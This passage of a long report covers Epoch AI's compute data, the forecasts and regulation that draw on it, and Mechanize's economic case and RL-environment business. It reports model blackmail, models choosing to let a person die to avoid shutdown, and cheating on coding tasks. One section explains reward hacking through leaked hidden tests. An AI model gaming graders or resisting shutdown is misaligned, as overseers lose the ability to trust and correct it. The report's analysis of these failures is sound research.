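Regulators could measure capability directly instead. Another study for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed combining scores on several benchmarks and setting a threshold for the total. This resembles the ECI and has the same problem of choosing the benchmarks. One proposed test was the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, on which o1 already scored 95 percent, so a regulator would have to keep replacing such tests. Benchmark scores are also available only after training, so they give less warning, and developers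 might try to keep their scores below the threshold.

A widely used model can do a lot of harm even if it isn't among the most capable. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal to count a model's users. Epoch and the DeepMind writers also suggested regulating particular uses of AI, or companies as a whole, which would avoid having to define training compute exactly. DeepMind would be subject to many of these rules, so it has an interest in which ones governments choose.

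Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much AI research their AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides up its compute. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so that they can check the figures. These measures could reveal a risk that training compute doesn't show, but only if the company is open with the evaluators.

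### From an Epoch figure to a forecast

Forecasters also use Epoch's figures to estimate when AI might match or exceed people. Two of the best known forecasts are *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In April 2025 Sevilla wrote on the EA Forum that both rely heavily on Epoch's work and that he disagrees with both. He wanted the research to be useful to people whatever they believed.

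Aschenbrenner's use of Epoch's training compute estimates is easy to follow. He wanted to know how much better models might become by the end of 2027, so he began with how much more compute OpenAI had used for each generation of GPT:

| Model | Year | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

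From GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute grew by a factor of between 2,000 and 10,000. Aschenbrenner called this 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Again drawing on Epoch's research, he added one or two more for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

Over the next four years, he expected two or three orders of magnitude from larger training runs and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total. That would roughly equal the previous jump, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student. He concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that could work on their own.

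Epoch's current growth rates give a similar result. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute grows by 4.6 orders of magnitude in four years, or by 5.9 with the sixfold estimate for algorithms. But Epoch's data can't show that an equal increase in effective compute will bring an equally impressive gain in ability, or that one more such gain is enough to automate research. Those two inferences are Aschenbrenner's own, and most of the disagreement is about them.

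So far compute has grown more slowly than he expected. Even Grok 4 used only about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 (1.4 orders of magnitude), and only a year of the forecast remains. Models have still improved quickly, so it seems that larger training runs mattered less than he thought and that reinforcement learning and better methods mattered more.

*AI 2027* puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as Epoch's central estimate. In the scenario, a fictional American company has a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025 and is building data centres for runs of 10^28. Grok 4 used about half as much compute as that public model. *AI 2027* drew on Epoch's numbers to help estimate how much computing power the company might have, but its date for AI that could replace human programmers depended more on METR's research on the length of tasks that models can complete.

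### AI companies, planners and investors

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic adapted the index for its safety evaluations of the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company combined public benchmarks with its own to track how quickly its models were improving.

Kaplan used Anthropic's version again in a debate between two leading developers about how to slow AI down. He used the method, which was developed partly at Epoch, to argue against relying on limits based on pretraining loss alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

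The clearest case for energy planners is a report that EPRI published with Epoch in 2025. It projected that a single leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. Utilities could use such figures to decide what to build, but that use is harder to document than the report itself.

Chip companies could also use Epoch AI's data, though each probably has better information about its own orders. Epoch AI publishes estimates of how many AI chips each supplier sells, and calculated that the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped had doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. It also found that the record for the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

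Sequoia and Bridgewater have paid for Epoch's work, but neither has said publicly which investments, if any, it affected. Aschenbrenner used Epoch's estimates in his essays and later started a hedge fund named after them, so the estimates may have influenced the fund's investments, but he had many other reasons to expect rapid progress.

Outside business, Epoch AI lists Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, among its partners.

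### The safety case for this research

People who worry about advanced AI have reason to want this kind of research, mainly because it could give governments time to prepare, make rules easier to enforce, and let people who disagree about AI argue from the same facts.

A long trend can give years of warning. A regulator who knows how fast training compute grows can estimate when the first model of a given size will arrive, and hire staff or prepare tests in advance. Legal notice comes much later. Erben and colleagues thought developers should notify the Commission about three or four weeks before training begins, once they have decided how much compute to use. However, the usefulness of the warning depends on the link between compute and ability, which has weakened.

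To help enforce the rules, Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report their compute in two ways, by counting operations and by counting chip-hours. A large difference between the results could reveal a mistake or a false report. They also suggested investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This might catch a developer that hides part of a training run, but it could also flag an honest company with a better method. Magic's claimed 50-fold saving, for example, would attract attention.

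International agreements to slow AI down could face a harder problem, because some proposals rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for these proposals. At 40 percent utilisation, about 11,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nine months. The largest data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so monitoring only sites of that size would miss many that could train such a model. The developer would still need methods as good as Anthropic's, which may give governments some time.

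A shared set of facts is valuable partly because policymakers have to act before they know how dangerous AI will be. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. They see California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But a law also has to cover the right events, and SB 53 didn't cover the hack carried out by OpenAI's systems that year, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

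Epoch has done well at supplying common facts. Sevilla, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* disagree about the future but use many of the same numbers. There is good evidence that people with power use Epoch's work, but much less that it changed their minds or that they would have acted differently without it. The Commission cited Epoch and commissioned work from its director, then kept the threshold he had advised it to raise. Anthropic changed how it measures its models, but it isn't known whether the ECI affected a decision to release one.

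California will soon have to decide whether its threshold still makes sense. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour a definition based on compute rather than benchmark scores. The department stopped taking public comments in June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

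## Why three Epoch researchers founded Mechanize

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett thought that AI would create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and that people would be better off if this happened soon. They had developed much of the economic argument at Epoch. Their critics disputed several of its steps, especially the conclusion that automating jobs quickly would be good.

### The launch

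Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced on 17 April 2025 that Mechanize's aim was "the full automation of the economy" (*Announcing Mechanize Inc*, 2025). They wanted to use simulated workplaces to teach AI models whole jobs, including long projects with no clear measure of success. They thought existing models were too unreliable for such work and too likely to go astray when carrying out long plans.

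The founders called the potential market "absurdly large", since American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. AI companies would probably earn much less than that by replacing them. If many companies sold AI labour, competition would push its price far below a human wage.

Mechanize's first investors included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who often invest together in AI companies; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch. AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn’t Helping Workers It’s Planning To Replace Them* also listed Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but by mid-2026 the investor list on Mechanize's website didn't include him.

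Much of the public reaction was hostile. TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) said it was hard to tell whether the startup was real or satire. A director at Epoch joked on X about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday. Some critics accused the founders of betraying Epoch's work, but many people disliked the goal itself. Dyos's *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025) noted that economists and policy experts had warned that such companies could cause mass unemployment.

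Besiroglu replied that wages could rise, because people would become more valuable in the jobs AI couldn't do. If wages fell instead, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. His argument for higher wages holds only while there are jobs AI can't do, and Mechanize aims to automate every job. Besiroglu added that the company would start with white-collar work, which doesn't require robots.

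That June the founders gave an interview to *The New York Times*, which The Star reprinted as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025). The article opened with the complaint that most technology executives used to have "the decency to lie" about replacing workers. Besiroglu said they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". According to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a summary of the interview, the founders thought this could take 10 to 30 years.

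Nine days after Mechanize launched, Erdil (2025) published a forecast that was slow by the standards of the AI industry. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gave a median of about 20 years for the automation of all remote work, with a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. Erdil estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. The chip company Nvidia would reach that much annual revenue in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at the same exponential rate, but Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000.

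Erdil checked this against the computing power of human brains. After twenty years of falling prices, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how efficiently AI will use its chips compared with a brain.

### How AI workers could speed up growth

The economic case for automating work starts from the fact that an economy can use its savings to buy more machines but not to produce more workers. If AI could do people's jobs, savings could expand the supply of labour too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that this could bring explosive growth, which they defined as 30 percent a year or more.

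Take an economy with 1,000 workers who each produce $30,000 a year. It saves a fifth of its output and spends the savings on AI workers, which cost $20,000 each with their equipment and are as productive as people. In the first year, output is $30 million, and the savings of $6 million buy 300 AI workers. The next year, 1,300 workers produce $39 million, and the savings buy 390 more. The growth rate is:

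saving rate × output per worker ÷ cost of an AI worker = 0.2 × $30,000 ÷ $20,000 = 30%

Growth rises further if a larger economy also finds better ways of doing things. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Suppose that productivity rises by that much whenever the workforce doubles, without any delay:

| Year | Output, constant productivity | Growth | Output, rising productivity | Growth |
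|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 million | | $30 million | |
| 1 | $39 million | 30% | $42 million | 41% |
| 2 | $51 million | 30% | $62 million | 45% |
| 3 | $66 million | 30% | $92 million | 50% |
| 4 | $86 million | 30% | $143 million | 55% |
| 5 | $111 million | 30% | $231 million | 62% |

Real research takes years to produce results, so the growth in the last column is too fast. But the column illustrates why many growth models predict an acceleration once AI can replace workers. More output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas.

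The numbers in this example are close to those in one case in the paper. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost about $15,000, if a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. With a saving rate of 20 percent, that was just cheap enough for 30 percent growth. If a brain does 10^16, the hardware costs ten times as much, and they thought explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. They expected those prices to halve about every two and a half years.

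Their result also depends on AI workers needing very little equipment. They put the American capital stock at $70 trillion for 165 million workers, or about $424,000 each. In the version of their model with the fastest growth, each AI worker has only about $6,400 of other capital. If each one needed as much as an American worker has now, the same saving rate would give growth of about 7 percent a year, which would still be remarkable but not explosive. The paper also left out the cost of robots, so its figures suit office work better than construction or farming.

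### What could stop the growth

Erdil and Besiroglu accepted that something scarce would eventually stop the process. They estimated that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy and build on about 100 times as much land before reaching natural limits. They thought neither limit was likely to prevent a period of explosive growth.

Work that only people can do is a more immediate limit. If a job consists of many steps done one after another, and AI makes nine-tenths of them instant, the job takes a tenth as long. If all the workers then move to the remaining steps, those go ten times as fast, so the economy produces 100 times as much. After that, the human steps limit further growth. But an economy growing 30 percent a year would take almost 18 years to grow that much, so the bottleneck might arrive only after a long boom.

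The ceiling is lower if more tasks can't be automated, or if extra work of one kind makes up less for a shortage of another. In the most pessimistic case that Erdil and Besiroglu tabulated, humans still do a quarter of tasks and output rises only eightfold. These ceilings also assume an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far too few to reach the ceilings. The supply has since grown, and in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the chips companies were installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

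Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections in the paper, including regulation, slow automation and people's preference for human service, and rated each as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own. They gave the objections more weight in combination, and concluded that explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not" if AI could do nearly all work. They were far from promising the abundance that Mechanize later described.

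### The GATE model

GATE, which Epoch released a month before the launch, simulates this feedback loop. All three founders worked on it. According to Epoch's documentation, Erdil started the project and built the first prototype, Besiroglu coordinated it, and Barnett helped with the writing and with choosing the settings.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a model in which effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximises a typical household's consumption over time.

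In Epoch AI's launch announcement for *GATE* (2025), the modeled economy grew at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent a year during automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI could do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent required AI to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

They also tried a more cautious version, in which investors were unsure how much AI could automate, AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who lost their jobs never moved to other tasks. The economy still grew 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and growth became explosive at about the point of full automation.

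Some of the model's results were hard to believe. With the default settings, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho themselves called that outcome extremely unlikely. In the model, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than 25 times what the industry spends on AI infrastructure even now. Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admitted that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see.

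The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, praised it as a framework for connecting AI with investment. GATE is more useful for that than as evidence for Mechanize's plan, because its designers assumed that AI could do any task with enough computing power and better algorithms, and that it wouldn't need robots to replace people. Epoch warned users not to treat the results as its forecasts.

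### Ordinary jobs and AI research

In its launch announcement, Mechanize bet against "geniuses in a data center", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei and other AI leaders expected much of the benefit to come from AI doing science. Erdil and Barnett had argued against this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

They pointed out that US output per hour of work grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and attributed only about a fifth of that growth to research and development spending. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Automating ordinary work should therefore produce more value than automating research.

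These figures cover research people have done so far, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if AI suddenly did a thousand times as much. Economic output is also an incomplete measure of the value of research. A cure for a common cancer could be worth much more to patients than the sales it adds to the economy.

Erdil and Barnett also thought that AI would automate many ordinary jobs before it could fully replace researchers. They reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involved laboratory equipment, planning or working with people. The example fits AI research less well, since AI researchers do most of their experiments on computers.

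Automating all work would include automating AI research. If AI systems could improve AI, the improved systems might do the research faster, and capabilities could rise very quickly even if the rest of the economy changed more slowly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *You Better Mechanize* that data for automating jobs is clearly dual-use, because it helps with everyday work and may also bring superintelligence closer. Mechanize, which sells its simulated workplaces to leading AI developers, is concentrating for now on software engineering, one of the jobs closest to AI research.

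Erdil had answered part of this objection in April 2025, arguing that AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon slow each other down. Erdil and Barnett noted that in American manufacturing, extra labour makes up for missing equipment only to a limited degree. If AI research worked the same way, the feedback would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Erdil still gave about a 10 percent chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months with little growth in chip supply.

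According to Mowshowitz, Besiroglu conceded on Patel's podcast that such an explosion would be quite likely if human-level AI arrived by 2027, because its arrival that soon would show that it didn't need very much compute. So the founders' confidence depended partly on their long timelines. Mowshowitz thought their plan could make sense if superintelligence was as far off as they believed, but would be dangerous if it was closer. In October 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI couldn't yet automate AI research, which is compatible with either view.

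The reply is also more about the order of events than their outcome. Erdil expected broad automation to eventually produce enough chips, data and money to accelerate AI research, so a company that hastens broad automation will probably hasten that acceleration too.

### Whether technology's course is fixed

That autumn, the founders gave a fuller justification in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. On this view, someone will build AI that replaces workers, and the only real choice is whether to help it arrive sooner.

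Their main evidence was that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of producing aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, separated for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

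The founders accepted that countries had restricted nuclear power, but thought this was easy because coal and gas were available. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Human cloning was a harder case for the founders, but they answered that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so countries had felt little pressure to pursue it.

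Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, accused Mechanize's founders of using inevitability to justify joining in. He replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. The order could matter a great deal if, for example, ways of checking AI systems arrived before the systems that most needed checking.

The historical examples don't settle this dispute, because they suggest only that the world rarely depends on a single inventor, not that governments can't delay a technology together. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that delay may be possible, and delay is what many people in the safety community want. If timing were fixed, Mechanize couldn't bring the benefits forward either.

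Erdil and Besiroglu had been more cautious in 2023. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth but wrote that such rules "may well be prudent". They also noted that training runs above about 10^27 FLOP would be large enough for governments to control for some time.

### Who would benefit

The 2025 essay argued for speed largely for the sake of people already alive. It said a fully automated economy could produce far more goods, ways to relieve chronic pain, and medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives. With every year of delay, some people would die before the cures arrived.

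The founders' argument for speed holds only if automation carries a small risk of human extinction. Roughly 60 million people die each year, a little under 1 percent of the world's population. Even if automation eventually prevented every death, bringing it forward by a year would save only about that many people. Hurrying would therefore do people alive today more harm than good if each year of speedup raised the chance of extinction by more than about 1 percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept much less risk.

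People could also survive and still do badly. Governments and employers have to take workers' interests into account partly because they need workers' labour. *Water Above the Ocean* is a useful criticism because its author also believes that technology largely determines history. The essay compares full automation with the resource curse, in which a government that lives off oil or minerals has less reason to look after its citizens. If rulers no longer needed anyone's labour, citizens would have to rely on the rulers' kindness or on political power that wasn't backed by economic value.

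Besiroglu's answer about dividends and welfare covers income but not power. Dividends go to people who own shares, and welfare depends on governments continuing to pay it. GATE doesn't address power either, because its planner acts for a single typical household and nobody in the model has to compete for a share of the gains. Democracies might distribute the gains well because there would be so much to distribute, but growth models don't test that political hope.

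### The reply to predictions of doom

In November 2025, the founders criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They said in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) that the book relied on parables and made no predictions that anyone could test on today's models.

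Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for having children, but people invented contraception and came to enjoy ice cream, so training an AI towards one goal might also give it other, strange goals. Barnett and colleagues thought this was a poor comparison. Evolution acts only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, so they saw it as closer to bringing up a child in a particular culture.

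A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay replied that developers have less control than this suggests. They can change every parameter, but rather than choosing each value, they choose a fairly simple measure of success and let an automatic procedure set the values. This weakens the founders' analogy, though it doesn't prove that the resulting goals will be dangerous.

The book also listed bad behaviour by real models. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this was rare and recognisably human, so it was poor evidence that AI systems have alien goals.

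It may still be evidence of danger. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be disastrous. Behaviour that is rare in any one conversation can happen often when millions of people use a model. The hack that OpenAI's systems carried out in 2026 was more serious than a bad chatbot answer, but people noticed and survived it, and the founders expect developers to learn from such failures.

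The founders argued that AI will become powerful gradually, as companies do. They expected it to pass through many stages at which it can resist control in some ways but can't take over the world, so that developers can find and fix problems at each stage. As evidence, they noted that models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Critics responded that evidence from weaker models isn't enough, because some problems may appear only in very capable systems. For instance, a model might learn to behave well whenever it expects a test.

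Several readers also complained that the founders had answered only one version of the case for AI risk. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known version, a powerful enough AI could do great harm by pursuing goals that leave out something people care about, even if those goals aren't alien. The founders had said in advance that the safety community has no standard argument, so they chose the book as the closest thing to one. A commenter defended that choice because the book was its authors' latest and most careful statement, but agreed that refuting it wouldn't refute everyone else's arguments.

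The founders' point about gradual progress also applies to the other versions, because developers could correct incomplete goals as well as alien ones. But developers need time to notice a problem, understand it and fix it before the next system arrives. Mechanize's aim of automating work as soon as possible could shorten that time, and the founders didn't address this in the essay.

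## What Mechanize builds, and its deal with Google

Mechanize calls its simulated workplaces RL environments, and each one contains tasks and an automatic grader. It currently focuses on software engineering, which its founders expect to be one of the most valuable uses of language models. According to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, Mechanize doesn't make a coding assistant for the public. Its customers use the environments to train and test their own models.

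### How an RL environment works

Take a made-up task involving the software of a small online shop:

1. The environment starts with a copy of the shop's code, which already works.
2. An instruction asks the model to add discount codes. A code takes 10 percent off the goods in any order over $50, but nothing off the delivery charge.
3. The model gets the tools a programmer would have. It can read and edit files, run commands and run the shop's existing tests.
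4. The model works until it decides it has finished or runs out of time. It attempts the task many times from the same starting point, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random.
5. The environment runs hidden tests on the finished code. One test places a $60 order with $5 delivery and checks that the customer pays $59. Another checks that an order of exactly $50 gets no discount.
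6. An attempt that passes every test gets a grade of 1, and any other attempt gets 0.

Mechanize's part ends there. The company that bought the environment uses the grades to adjust its model. One common method compares each attempt with the average for its group:

advantage = grade − average grade of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average grade is 0.25, so the two successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25. The developer changes the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Over many tasks, useful habits such as checking the code before finishing should become more common.

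If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. So a task is useful only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. As models improve, they begin to solve their old tasks every time, and developers need harder ones.

This kind of training gives a model very little feedback for the amount of work it does. In pretraining, the model learns from every token it predicts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that in RL the model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single grade. A wrong grade can therefore waste a lot of computation.

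### How a weak grader rewards cheating

A model learns to do whatever earns a high grade, even if the person who wrote the task wanted something else. Suppose someone left the hidden tests for the online shop in the project's version history, the record of past changes to the code. A model that found them could write code that recognises the test orders and returns the expected totals, which would earn a grade of 1 without adding discount codes.

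If one of eight attempts solves the task honestly and three pass by cheating, the average grade is 0.5 and all four have the same advantage. The developer then reinforces all four, three of which cheated, so the model becomes more likely to look for leaked answers in its next task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026), in *Introducing GBA Eval*, describe this fault and several others in public coding benchmarks, which they treat as almost the same as RL environments. Some benchmarks do leave solutions, or even the grader's own code, in the version history. Others use a language model as the grader and give it criteria so vague that the score depends on how the model interprets them.

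A grader can also be too strict. If a hidden test for the shop required the message "Code accepted", which the instruction never mentioned, correct solutions would fail and the model would learn to guess at unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis in which OpenAI found that nearly 60 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems it examined had tests that would reject correct solutions.

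The forum post *We need to RL less* blames reward hacking partly on tasks at the very limit of a model's ability, and recommends tasks that the model can solve in about four tries on average. It also recommends catching cheating during training, making graders harder to fool and checking that an honest solution exists. However, a model may need very hard tasks to learn skills it doesn't yet have.

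### The expected "GPT-3 moment"

Mechanize's founders set out their technical plan two months after the launch, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model on a large body of text and then trained it again for each job. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could do many new tasks when given a few examples. The founders predicted a similar change in reinforcement learning. They thought that models trained in a few environments did badly outside them, and that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar work.

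They estimated how much practice this would take by asking how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them all. The founders estimated that DeepSeek had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP for this stage. They then scaled up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which they considered comparable to the pretraining of a leading model:

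6 years × (6 × 10^26 ÷ 6 × 10^23) = 6,000 years

This assumes the model attempts each task as many times as DeepSeek-R1 did. The founders weren't sure it would, so they rounded the answer to about 10,000 years. They compared this with the human effort behind a single very large software project, such as Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

Nobody could write that many tasks from scratch at a reasonable price. The founders' solution was "replication training", in which a model rebuilds software that already exists. The model receives a detailed specification, and the grader checks whether its program behaves identically to the original. The founders suggested starting with simple command-line programs that encrypt files, then moving on to websites, professional software and games.

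The method uses the huge amount of software on the internet, much as pretraining uses text. It should also teach models to follow long instructions exactly, notice their own mistakes and keep working when something goes wrong. An almost correct encryption program is useless, so the model can't succeed with work that only looks good.

But people still have to write thorough tests, which takes a lot of engineering. Programmers also rarely need to make an exact copy of an existing program, except when they move it to a new system or replace old code. The founders acknowledged both problems and doubted that replication training would be enough to automate all work. A model trained this way might build complex software from a precise design but still be poor at management or at deciding what to build. They saw the method as a step towards a later one that they couldn't yet describe.

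### Why cheap tasks might waste compute

A developer can pay engineers to make a few tasks by hand, or use software to generate many similar ones cheaply. In August 2025, founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that within about a year developers would prefer quality and pay a few thousand dollars for each task.

They based this on the cost of the compute used in training. At the time, xAI charged $15 per million tokens of Grok 4's output. The founders had seen models write about 100,000 tokens per attempt on the hardest tasks, and they expected this to grow fivefold in a year, following a trend that Epoch had measured. They assumed 64 attempts per task, the number they gave for DeepSeek-R1, and thought a developer would use each task in about five training runs:

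| | August 2025 | Forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Cost of 64 attempts | $96 | $480 |
| Cost over five training runs | $480 | $2,400 |

The founders compared buying poor tasks to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. If a developer spends $2,400 on compute for a task, buying a better task for $200 instead of a poor one for $100 would add only 4 percent to the total cost. The better task would be worth buying if it made the training even 5 percent more useful.

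That is a good argument against $100 tasks but a weaker one for tasks that cost thousands. Tasks and compute can both be necessary without deserving equal spending. Suppose the benefit of training is proportional to

(spending on tasks)^a × (spending on compute)^b

For a fixed budget, the best ratio of task spending to compute spending is then a to b. If a is a tenth of b, the developer should spend about $240 on a task that uses $2,400 of compute. The founders didn't estimate this ratio. They also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, because Mechanize makes the expensive kind of task and used the essay to recruit engineers.

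Their two essays together imply a very large market. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. If each task would take a person eight hours, the developer would need about 11 million tasks, which would cost $26 billion at $2,400 each. If each would take a working month, or about 160 hours, the developer would need only about 550,000 tasks, which would cost $1.3 billion. So the plan looks much more affordable with very long tasks, as long as they don't cost much more to build than short ones. Copying existing software could help keep that cost down, since other people have already done most of the design.

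### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar calculation two weeks later and got lower numbers. His post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) mainly argued that better environments wouldn't push AI progress above its existing trend. He also estimated that a leading company could plausibly spend $1 billion on environments, which would buy a million at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

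Greenblatt guessed that a hard software task would use $10 to $1,000 of compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. A commenter, jsd, cited Mechanize's essay as support for high spending. Greenblatt, who hadn't seen the essay before, replied that it overstated what developers would spend on the average environment by "maybe 10x or more" but was right that spending would rise.

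jsd then looked for the source of the disagreement. Mechanize's 64 attempts in five training runs come to 320 attempts, well within Greenblatt's range, so the main difference was in the cost of each attempt. Mechanize put it at $7.50, and jsd thought 500,000 tokens was reasonable for hard software tasks, some of which take millions.

Greenblatt gave several reasons for the lower figure. Developers also train on many smaller tasks, which lower the average. They charge customers more for tokens than the compute costs, perhaps three times as much. Greenblatt also expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute. Developers already had an efficient way to buy more chips, but would struggle to buy many more good environments quickly.

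Correcting only for the difference in token prices would reduce Mechanize's $2,400 to about $800. Whether a developer should make that correction depends on what else it could do with the chips. Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because a developer that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. This makes sense if the developer could sell everything its chips produce, but a developer with spare chips gives up much less.

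By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than the tenfold gap suggests. Greenblatt found it more believable that companies would pay Mechanize's price for some excellent environments, and accepted that the gap was smaller for the hardest software tasks. Mechanize wants to sell that kind of task, so it could do well even if the average environment stayed cheap.

A reader of the copy on Redwood Research's blog made the opposite criticism, that Greenblatt's compute estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader expected about 100 rounds of training with 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts in all. But that seems to be the total for a whole training run, which normally covers many tasks, so it doesn't show that each task needs 10,000 attempts.

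AI companies rarely publish what they pay for environments, so it is hard to tell whether the typical price reached a few thousand dollars by August 2026, as Mechanize predicted.

### GBA Eval

Mechanize's commercial environments are confidential, but in May 2026 it released a public example called GBA Eval. In it, a model has 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, Nintendo's 2001 handheld console. An emulator is a program that imitates a machine closely enough to run its software. The model must write the emulator from scratch in the programming language Rust, and the emulator must be able to run in a web browser.

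The console suits automatic grading because it has no clock or other source of chance. Events that seem random depend on exactly when the player presses each button, so the same presses at the same moments always produce the same game. People who try to finish games as fast as possible sometimes use this to control those events.

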